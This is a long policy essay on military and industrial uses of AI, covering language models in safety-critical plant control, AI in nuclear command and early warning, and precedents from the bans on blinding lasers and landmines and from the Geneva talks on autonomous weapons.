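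Given the rules and the machine's state, the four models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs right. A plain program that applied the rules got all 15, because the same rules defined the correct answers. The models were small and far from the best available, so a leading model would probably do better. But no model can tell from a typed command whether someone's arm is in the machine. The targeting staff who approved the strike on Minab had a similar problem, because they relied on old images.

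Language models also write programs for industrial controllers. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) describes an attempt to generate these programs for pipelines and factories, in which even GPT-4 often produced code that failed to compile and lacked safety components. Missing safety components are much more dangerous than compile errors, because code that doesn't compile can't run. Newer models program far better than GPT-4, but an engineer still has to notice when a safety component is missing.

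It is hard to tell how common such uses are. An executive at the security firm Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that organisations were rushing AI into operational environments without enough rigour, but he gave no numbers and his company stands to gain from the warning. CyberScoop's example of a model misreading the sensors at a water-treatment plant is hypothetical. Accident reports would be better evidence, but plant owners have little reason to publish near misses.

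### The systems that certification keeps out

Strict certification can also lead to deaths. If a plant's operators mishandle emergencies more often than a language model would, more emergencies will be mishandled while evidence for the model is collected. Suppose operators fail in one emergency in 50 and the model in one in 200. For every 1,000 emergencies that people handle while the model waits for approval, there will be 15 extra failures.

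*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) offers the best evidence for this view. Alhazmi, who works for the Saudi chemical company SABIC, put Claude Sonnet 5 in charge of a simulated chemical plant when something went wrong. The model could not move valves directly. It could adjust the targets of the ordinary controls within limits, switch on protective functions that engineers had prepared, or order a shutdown, and a program checked each proposal. It kept the plant within its limits in all 39 runs of 48 hours, while basic control failed in 15. Removing the checks did not change the outcome. Across four set-ups with three different models, 3 of 156 runs ended in an emergency shutdown. In one of them, Sonnet 5 was set to reason less and misdiagnosed a fault it handled correctly at the higher setting, so even a change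 of settings could invalidate earlier tests.

The 39 successes in 39 runs are weaker evidence than they appear. The plant needed rescuing in only 15 of those runs, and 15 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18 per cent, which is too high even for level 1. A conventional controller designed for the plant and a simple table of rules also succeeded every time, so certification would have kept out only what older software could already do here. The model was better at diagnosis, naming the cause in all 15 emergencies while the table named it in 2. That could matter in an emergency that engineers had not prepared for, but Alhazmi did not test any such emergencies or compare the model with human operators.

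Alhazmi also left the independent shutdown system in place and claimed no safety integrity level. This arrangement could still be hard to certify, because ISO/IEC considers AI to affect safety indirectly if it changes how often a shutdown system has to act. If the model belongs in Class III, there was no known method for approving that indirect role either.

A fairer test might compare the model with what it replaces. ISO/IEC lists such a criterion, known by its French initials GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the old one. If operators really fail once in 50 emergencies, 149 successes in a row could show that a model does better, far fewer than the 3,000 needed for level 3. Regulators would first need to know how often operators fail, and the emergencies in the test would have to resemble real ones. Supporters of autonomous weapons could reasonably ask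 for the weapons to be compared with soldiers in the same way.

### Who can punish a mistake

CISA's advice is voluntary, but a plant owner who ignores it takes a risk. A safety regulator can fine the company or close the plant. An insurer that distrusts the shutdown system can raise the premium or refuse cover, which may stop a project that depends on a bank loan. After an accident, injured neighbours can sue the owner and often the manufacturer too. Their lawyers would ask why the company ignored the advice of nine government agencies not to let a language model make the decision.

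In combat, American armed forces face very little of the pressure that outside regulators and insurers put on power plants and factories. Their own department regulates them, and its officials approve and test weapons under Directive 3000.09 and can waive the senior review. The federal government generally bears its own losses instead of buying insurance, and commercial policies usually exclude war.

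Courts rarely push weapons suppliers to make their products safer either. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the US government and companies that had helped to build Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because American law bars suits over combat activities in wartime, and the court extended that protection to the companies. The United States later paid compensation in a settlement with Iran. Commanders can still face a court martial and Congress can cut a weapon's budget, but neither gives a supplier the same reason as the threat of a lawsuit to prove its product safe before selling it.

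Armies could adopt the independent shutdown system without any of these outside pressures. A small conventional program on a drone could keep the warhead disarmed outside a fixed area or after a set time, whatever commands a language model sent. Engineers know how to test such a program because it compares position and time with numerical limits. No sensor measures whether a man in that area is a soldier or a farmer, so the program would protect people outside the area much better than those inside it.

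## Artificial intelligence and the decision to launch nuclear weapons

Nuclear-armed states are bringing AI into the systems that detect attacks, but several have promised that a person will decide whether to launch. The third reading of the claim, that a language model will make that decision, therefore has much less support than the readings about ordinary weapons.

### Six parts of nuclear command

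Armed forces call the whole system nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Satellites and radars give early warning of missiles in flight, and intelligence staff look for signs that an enemy is preparing to fire. Planners prepare strike options in advance. Communication links carry warnings to the leader and orders to the forces. The leader decides whether to launch, and crews carry out the order.

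Most of the public evidence on AI in these systems is American, and it is strongest for early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that American warning systems already use semi-automated tools to detect and track missiles, but that people still interpret the results. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. It is unclear whether the software is in service. Agahi also describes proposed software that would compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier ones, or detect faulty sensors.

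The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in September 2026 to combine intelligence data from satellites, radars and other sources and find connections that analysts might miss. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues from contracts and commanders' statements that AI is also entering "left of launch" work, which means predicting and preventing a missile launch. Contracts and statements are better evidence of what the Pentagon wants to do than of what already works.

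Less is known about communication and planning. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), the researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Depp mention work on AI to protect NC3 against cyberattack, but say that at the Pentagon nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to uses such as intelligence analysis and office work. Congress has encouraged the use of AI in planning, but no public source seems to describe a nuclear war plan that AI helped write.

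Nobody has reported that AI is used to decide on or carry out a nuclear launch, or that any government has a programme to use it for either. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is mildly reassuring, but a government would be unlikely to advertise such a project in a public tender.

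### What the experts called inevitable

In 2025 WIRED reported that nuclear experts considered combining AI with nuclear weapons inevitable. The reporter says in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* that he had spoken to about a dozen of them in Chicago, which is enough to show what some well-informed people expect but is not a survey.

The experts also told the reporter that AI was probably already being mixed with nuclear weapons. That fits missile-tracking software and cybersecurity well, but they can hardly have meant the launch decision, since nobody claims that a computer makes it today. The reporter also cites a speech in which Anthony Cotton, the general in charge of America's nuclear weapons, said his forces needed AI, but Cotton could want it for better analysis without wanting it to make the launch decision.

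Some people fear a "slippery slope," which Al-Sibai's *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War* describes as ending either with AI holding the power to launch or with leaders relying on its guidance so heavily that they launch on its advice. A government would have to decide to give AI the power to launch, and would probably face opposition, but leaders' reliance on AI can grow without any such decision.

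### Why leaders would keep the decision

AI Frontiers argues that no government is ever likely to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine. Part of the argument is technical, since nobody has data from a nuclear war to train a model on, and an enemy could feed the model false signals. The main argument is political. Leaders are confident in their own judgement, and one who would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice would not let it decide whether to destroy a country. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, holds the authority to launch.

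AI Frontiers adds that armed forces have little use for AI in deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. Maven helps officers find and strike thousands of moving or hidden targets over weeks. Nuclear weapons are mostly meant for large targets that planners chose long ago, so the work that AI speeds up is already done.

The argument that leaders will keep the launch decision to themselves is persuasive for a leader who is alive and has time to think. It is weaker for one who expects to be killed in the first minutes of a war, because there may then be nobody left to make the decision. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to other people in various circumstances. So leaders do give up this power when they fear they won't be able to use it, though so far only to people.

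### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that five American Minuteman missiles were about 20 minutes from Soviet territory. Procedure required the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report this to his superiors. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, correctly judged the alarm to be false and did not pass it on.

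The political scientist Nathan Orlando, whose article RTVI's *Американский Think Tank* summarises, thinks a report of an attack from Petrov would almost certainly have led to a Soviet launch. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it could have. That seems the safer judgement, because his superiors might also have wondered why there were only five missiles.

Petrov used his idea of what an American attack would look like, which was not in the sensor data. A programmer could have written a rule that five missiles are too few to be a first strike. But somebody would have had to think of the rule beforehand, and an enemy who learned of it could have launched five missiles at Moscow. The episode shows that a person can stop a false alarm, but a less independent officer might have followed the procedure.

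An earlier American case shows that a warning system can assign a very high certainty to a false alarm. Orlando writes that on 5 October 1960 a radar station in Greenland warned the North American air defence command of a Soviet missile attack with a certainty of 99.9 per cent. The radar had picked up the Moon rising over Norway. The station corrected the error before anyone told the president.

### How often an alarm is real

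Even a very good sensor will mostly raise false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. The sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Over a million days there will be about 100 false alarms and one real attack. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

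(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1 per cent. A leader who launched at every alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake about a hundred times for each real attack he answered.

If better AI software cut false alarms to one day in 100,000, an alarm would still be real only 9 per cent of the time. A second sensor helps much more, provided that it is independent. If it is as good as the first and both raise the alarm, the probability of an attack rises to 99 per cent. But if one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also fools the second, because both use the same software or both detect the Moon, the probability is only 9 per cent.

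How likely an attack seemed before the alarm matters just as much. Suppose a crisis raises the chance of an attack that day from one in a million to one in 1,000. An alarm from the same sensor is then real about 91 per cent of the time. That figure may be correct if the crisis is as dangerous as it looks, but it gives great influence to the person or system that supplies the initial estimate.

The Soviet Union had a computer program called VRYAN that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz report that its users gave it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. The program's bias contributed to a scare in November 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. VRYAN was an intelligence tool and did not control any missiles. The Pentagon now plans to use more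 AI in intelligence.

### When there is no time to check

Short warning times do not change the 1 per cent. They take away the chance to improve on it before someone has to decide.

AI Frontiers puts the traditional time for verifying an attack and weighing a response at 15 to 30 minutes. In that time, officers can check a satellite warning against radar and telephone the station that raised the alarm. Defenders may have less than ten minutes against hypersonic gliders, which are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles but are detected later because they manoeuvre around sensors. Orlando thinks the time could fall to three minutes. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have always had less than half an hour.

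A leader with three minutes to decide may have to either launch on an alarm that is probably false or risk losing his missiles on the ground. If he has submarines that would survive a first strike, he can wait and retaliate later. The pressure to decide quickly is greatest for a country whose weapons are few or easy to find.

AI could relieve some of this pressure. Software that distinguished real launches from false alarms within seconds would leave the leader more of the three minutes to think. Some of the scholars that Schwartz and Horowitz review expect better warning systems to increase stability for this reason. However, the leader would have even less opportunity to question the software.

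### Advice in a simulated crisis

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an undergraduate thesis on whether people would question an AI's assessment. The 113 participants went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they saw 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Some also received an assessment that supposedly came from a specialised language model, though Tao had written it for the experiment.

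After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not look alarming, but the supposed AI estimated a 67 per cent chance of a launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 per cent launched the strike, compared with 8.8 per cent of those who had no AI advice. A third group had seen the AI make an obvious mistake in an earlier crisis, and 9.1 per cent of them launched the strike.

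The samples were small: the percentages appear to represent 11 of 35 people with reliable advice and 3 of 34 without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is therefore roughly 5 to 41 percentage points. The AI's advice probably did make people more willing to launch, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Most participants (68 per cent) reported no significant relevant expertise, and the results come from a single test scenario. Tao also notes that no group received the same advice from a human expert, so people may simply have deferred to an adviser with a good record.

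Tao thinks the bias could be larger or smaller in a real crisis. A president might be more careful than a survey participant because the stakes are real, or less careful because of stress and years of good experience with the system. The experiment is still a fair reply to AI Frontiers because every participant kept the decision. A leader who would never hand it over could follow the system's recommendation when there are three minutes to decide. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, an expert said that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations in the same way.

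### The Soviet dead hand

The Soviet Union came closest to automating a launch. During the Cold War it deployed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. Once someone switched it on, Perimeter monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and the communications link to the leadership no longer worked, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

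Perimeter shows that at least one government has given a machine a role in this decision, because the system determined when the authority to launch passed to someone else. But its designers still left the launch to a person. It is hard to say how free that person would have been. An officer in a bunker would have known little beyond what the system indicated, and might have felt that the decision had already been made.

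One argument for automating nuclear retaliation is that an enemy gains less from striking first if retaliation is certain, and a leader who trusts the system has less reason to launch on an uncertain alarm. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States may need an automated response system based on AI because new weapons leave too little time to respond. Few people agree with them. Two former American officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discuss in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States doesn't.

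A dead hand like Perimeter does not need a language model. Perimeter's conditions were simple enough to write down, and its value depended on doing exactly what its designers intended. In simulated crises, language models often gave different answers to the same question, so adding one would make such a system less predictable. A government that wanted a dead hand today would probably still build it from sensors and fixed rules. That would be frightening, but it would not fulfil the third reading.

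### Automation as a threat

A leader might also automate a launch to frighten an opponent. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver knows he can't swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a nuclear threat could work the same way. Opponents doubt that a leader would start a war that would destroy his own country, but a computer programmed to launch would do so regardless of the consequences.

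They tested this in Britain with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In one version Vladimir Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Among 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the estimated probability of a nuclear strike by about 12 percentage points. In a second study, with about 1,060 people and less pointed wording, participants again found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

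The researchers then surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who thought a nuclear strike about equally likely with automation (39.1 per cent) and without it (38.5 per cent). But the MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the threat when it was automated. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that automated threats were "more credible" and made respondents more willing to back down, but only the second effect appeared among the MPs. In the original paper, they call the incentive to automate "somewhat limited".

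The incentive is probably weaker still outside an experiment. In the experiment, participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real opponent would wonder whether the leader had secretly kept a way to switch it off, which any sane leader would want. The computer could also launch by mistake, or a hacker could make it launch.

### What governments have promised

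The United States, Britain, France and China have made policy commitments to limit AI and automation in nuclear command, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Their list does not include Russia, which inherited Perimeter, or India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, so the commitments cover four of the nine nuclear-armed states.

China made its commitment in November 2024, when President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp consider this a valuable first step. AI Frontiers describes the agreement as easy to explain because neither leader would have considered an alternative to human control.

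Congress followed in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to the two presidents' position. The section carries no penalty. It also covers how a president's decision is carried out rather than how the president reaches it, so a president who launched because an AI system recommended it would not have breached it. The section supports the use of AI in early warning and planning.

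In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. These steps would help after a false alarm, when each side needs to find out quickly what the other is doing.

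Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A nuclear launch is surely a major military operation, though Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. The understanding he described is broader than the 2024 one but vaguer, because being "involved" could mean approving a launch or switching on the system that later launches.

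VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

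Trump and Xi also met Putin in Shenzhen, which could have brought Russia into the commitment. The three leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Russia does not seem to have made any promise about AI at the meeting.

### Why the restraint has held, and what could weaken it

Governments have kept people in charge of nuclear launches mainly because they want to. Leaders give up nothing they value by promising to keep the decision, and a machine would save them only a few minutes. No rival gains an obvious advantage by automating, so the prisoner's dilemma that drives the adoption of drones hardly arises. The promises are more a result of this preference than a cause of it. If the preference changed, the promises would not hold for long, because outsiders can't inspect the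 software in a command bunker.

The preference depends on leaders believing that their weapons would survive a first strike. Shorter warning times weaken that belief. Vaddi and McGuire discuss future AI that could find submarines at sea, which would weaken it too. Leaders who thought their submarines were exposed would have a stronger reason to want a dead hand, or to launch at the first alarm. A country that expects an enemy to disable its missiles before a war, through "left of launch" operations, also has a reason to use them early.

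Diplomatic conditions are also getting worse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. China has little reason to accept limits while it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Schwartz and Horowitz expect China to have about 1,500 warheads by 2035.

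It is very unlikely that any government will give a language model the launch decision in the next decade or two. It is much more likely that a frightened leader will base the decision on a false or overconfident AI assessment, and current promises do little to prevent this. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for turning the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Governments could, for example, require confirmation from two kinds of sensor that share no software, and show leaders how often past alarms were false alongside the system's confidence level. They could also let officers and presidents see the software fail badly in exercises. In Tao's experiment, seeing such failures was enough to make people recheck the evidence.

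## Earlier bans on blinding lasers and landmines

Leaders lose little by keeping the decision to launch nuclear weapons for themselves, so their restraint is weak evidence of how they would treat weapons their armies want. Two treaties from the 1990s better test the premise that restraints never last, or at least never change much. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. In 1997 many states banned anti-personnel landmines, after decades of use and without the United States, Russia or China.

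### Lasers designed to blind

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. When Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), written by a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes what changed their minds. The Committee held four meetings of laser specialists, doctors, lawyers and officials between 1989 and 1991. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, so one of the meetings compared how soldiers cope with sudden blindness and with other injuries.

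Two products then showed that the threat was real. In spring 1995 the Chinese arms maker Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, and its leaflet said it could injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on a rifle and could blind people permanently from up to a kilometre away. In January 1995, the United States had been the only country at the preparatory talks to oppose a ban altogether. Human Rights Watch published a critical report in May, 51 members of Congress signed a letter in July, and the Pentagon reversed its position on 1 September. States adopted the ban in Vienna six weeks later.

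The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if they also have other combat functions. It does not prohibit making them, because several states objected that a production ban would require inspections. Lasers that measure distances or guide bombs remain legal even if they sometimes blind someone by accident, and so do "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily.

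The Pentagon cancelled the Laser Countermeasure System in October 1995. The system's stated purpose was to jam optical sights, which the protocol arguably allows, so the Pentagon may have given up more than it had to. The evidence about the Chinese weapon is weaker, since Doswald-Beck mentions only "indications" that Norinco had taken it off the market.

The protocol banning blinding lasers came into force in 1998. The United Nations lists 109 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, judge that it has worked "remarkably well". There seems to be no confirmed case since 1995 of an army trying to blind enemy soldiers permanently. In 2018, however, the Pentagon said lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen, which China denied.

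Scharre and Lamberth attribute part of this success to how little armies give up under the ban. An army that wants to stop a sniper from aiming can dazzle him instead of blinding him. This supports the reader of Carpenter's blog who doubted the example because the Pentagon had been content to sign. But the Pentagon was content to sign only in the last weeks, when one of its own weapons was almost in production. Without the ban, blinding rifles would probably have become ordinary equipment in at least two armies.

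### What the landmine treaty changed

Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 countries signed the landmine treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer mines that explode when a person steps on them or comes near. They may still use mines designed for vehicles, and mines that a soldier sets off by remote control after seeing the enemy. The treaty therefore distinguishes weapons triggered by the victim from weapons a soldier decides to fire. If a landmine counts as an autonomous weapon, as de Roucy-Rochegonde suggested, most of the world's governments have already banned one kind of autonomous weapon.

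The treaty greatly reduced stocks and production. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual survey by the campaign against landmines. More than 50 countries had made anti-personnel mines before the treaty. By 2025 the survey listed 12 producers, all outside the treaty, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be actively making or developing mines. China was on the list because it had not promised to stop permanently, and the United States was not on it.

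Some countries that never joined the treaty also stopped selling mines abroad. The United States suspended its exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty didn't cause that decision. It may have helped the suspension last until late 2024, when Washington announced two shipments to Ukraine.

The effect on casualties is harder to measure. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, but had risen to 19 a day by 2025, or 6,929 in the year. Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 1,891 for Myanmar and 1,602 for Syria, so half of the recorded casualties were in two countries outside the treaty. Membership might not have prevented them, because Myanmar is in a civil war and Syrians are returning to farmland that armies mined during the war there.

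In 2024 improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties, more than the 1,540 caused by manufactured anti-personnel mines. A treaty can close factories and eliminate stockpiles, but a rebel group can still make a mine from fertiliser and a pressure plate, much as it could build a weapon around an open-weight model.

The treaty also did little to restrain countries outside it once they were fighting a major war. Russia has used mines in Ukraine on a scale not seen for decades, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. The Trump administration reversed American limits on landmines in 2025. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* reports evidence that American forces may have dropped anti-vehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026.

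### Why five members left

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have now left the treaty, the first countries to do so. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia, and they gave the security situation in their region as the reason. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The combined total is equivalent to 29 per cent of all the mines that members have destroyed.

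The treaty's withdrawal rules encourage a government that fears war to leave early. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the country is at war by then, it stays bound until the war ends. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) calls this unlawful, and several governments have objected. Ukraine has meanwhile been making and using mines, including some that it 3D-prints or drops from drones.

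Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the campaign against landmines, doubts that mines will help the countries that left. She thinks their governments want to show voters that they are doing something, and asks how a mine could stop a drone, according to the Russian news site The Insider. Mines can't stop drones, but an invading army also needs soldiers and vehicles on the ground, and Russian minefields did a great deal to halt Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

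Finland and Poland both joined the treaty in 2012, when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely. Their governments later came to believe they needed mines more, although the mines themselves had changed little. The treaty still has 162 members, including Lebanon, which joined in 2026 during a conflict.

### Submarines and merchant ships

An earlier attempt at restraint failed almost as soon as war began. In 1930, and again in 1936, naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before its crew and passengers were safe. To obey, a submarine had to surface, where the merchant ship could sink it with a single gun or radio for help. The submarine also had no room for survivors. Germany had accepted the rule, but one of its submarines torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning on the first day of Britain's war in September 1939. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine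 attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of the raid on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists the submarine rules as a case where states sincerely wanted restraint but could not maintain it in wartime. Scharre and Lamberth attribute much of the failure to the kind of rule, because states tend to follow complete bans, such as "no gas", better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others.

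A rule that a person must approve each target has the same weakness, because a crew that obeys it can't complete the attack when the enemy jams the radio link. Obeying the rule puts soldiers at the greatest disadvantage in the middle of a battle. The ban on blinding lasers almost never puts them at such a disadvantage.

### Conditions for a lasting ban

Scharre and Lamberth say a ban's success depends on whether states want it and whether they can make it work. They build on lists by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both treat a weapon's effectiveness as probably the most important factor. States weigh that effectiveness against how horrible the weapon seems. A ban is easier to keep if it is clear what is prohibited, breaches are visible and few states can make the weapon.

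A ban is much more likely to succeed if the weapon has low military value, but this isn't strictly necessary. Poison gas is useful even when it kills nobody, because it forces soldiers to fight in masks that make it hard to breathe, see and aim. Yet most states have stopped using it in war. Scharre and Lamberth think states hold back partly because of the suffering gas causes and partly because they fear the enemy would use it too. They also find that whether an agreement is legally binding makes little or no difference to its success.

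The table applies five of these conditions to autonomous weapons and to language models that propose targets for a person to approve.

| Condition | Autonomous weapons | Language models that propose targets |
|---|---|---|
| Low military value | No. They are useful against jamming and mass drone attacks, though less so when a pilot can see the target. | Apparently not. Commanders praise the speed, but nobody has published how much the model adds. |
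| A clear line | Possibly. "No machine may choose a person to attack" is clear, but "appropriate levels of human judgment" is not. | No. The same model can summarise a report in the morning and rank targets in the afternoon. |
| Visible breaches | Rarely. A drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that doesn't. | Hardly ever. The software runs inside a headquarters or a data centre. |
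| Public revulsion | Some. Thousands of people have campaigned against "killer robots", but no confirmed attack has become a symbol. | Little so far. After the Minab strike, much of the blame fell on commanders and old data. |
| Few capable states | No. Small companies build the guidance modules. | No. Anyone can download an open-weight model. |

A ban on autonomous weapons that hunt people looks more achievable than a ban on all autonomous weapons. Armies would give up less, because they could keep Phalanx and other missile defences, and people are more likely to be repelled by a weapon that hunts humans. Even the narrower ban would have a gap, because a drone that picks a lorry as its target also kills the driver.

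Scharre and Lamberth suggest making breaches easier to see by banning things that an observer can recognise from the outside. States could, for example, prohibit all small armed drones, whatever software they run. That was a bold idea in 2022 and is probably hopeless now, since Ukrainian companies alone make millions of FPV drones a year.

Language models that propose targets meet almost none of the conditions. A complete ban would be clear, but armies would have to give up a tool they already use, and nobody could check that they had. A partial rule would probably resemble the submarine rules, allowing the models as long as officers take the time to examine each proposed target.

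### Doubts about lists of conditions

In *House of Cards* (1992), the British-American strategist Colin Gray argued that states that might fight each other need arms control but are too hostile to agree on it, while states friendly enough to agree don't need it. If so, a list headed by "low military value" is mostly another way of saying that governments give up weapons they don't want.

Gray's argument is persuasive for decisive weapons such as nuclear weapons. No weapon is more horrible, yet South Africa is the only country that has built them and then given them up. His argument is less persuasive for moderately useful weapons. Governments found landmines useful enough to own tens of millions of them, yet those that joined the treaty destroyed theirs. Many of these governments had no hostile neighbour, which supports Gray's argument, but they also stopped supplying mines to countries that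 did.

The conditions are also hard to judge before the outcome is known. An analyst in 2012 might well have decided that mines had little value for Finland, while an analyst in 2026 would decide the opposite. There are too few cases to settle which conditions matter most. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and there have been only a few dozen serious attempts to restrict a weapon, so most combinations have one example or none.

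No one can calculate a success rate from blinding lasers, landmines and submarines either, because scholars write about these cases for how they turned out. Weapons that governments quietly decided not to build leave much less of a record. Choosing cases this way can bias the conclusion in either direction. Hammes uses the medieval ban on crossbows, which failed completely, to argue that bans don't work. Scharre and Lamberth contrast it with Japan, whose rulers brought gunsmiths under state control from 1607 and let firearms almost disappear from their armies for 250 years. The rulers never formally banned guns, and they could do without them only until American warships sailed into Tokyo Bay in 1853.

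## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

In 2013 governments agreed to hold talks in Geneva on limits to autonomous weapons. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draft an international instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

### One objection is enough

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to limit weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its rules on specific weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in separate protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it.

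The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state's objection defeats a proposal. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that this tends to reduce any deal to weak terms that every party can accept. A state that dislikes a protocol could let the others adopt it and refuse to join, but opponents block protocols anyway, presumably because one that most governments had accepted would make the weapons harder to sell and to defend in public.

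An advantage of consensus is that the rules it produces usually have the support of the major military powers, as the laser ban did. But it has produced few rules. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which retells a Guardian article, the parties have adopted no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. They did agree on a protocol in 2003, but it deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

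### Ten years of experts

Experts first met informally in 2014, and a formal group of government experts began work in 2017. In November 2023 the parties asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Human Rights Watch (2024) reported. By then many governments were frustrated with the group's lack of progress, and they told the UN secretary-general so, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*.

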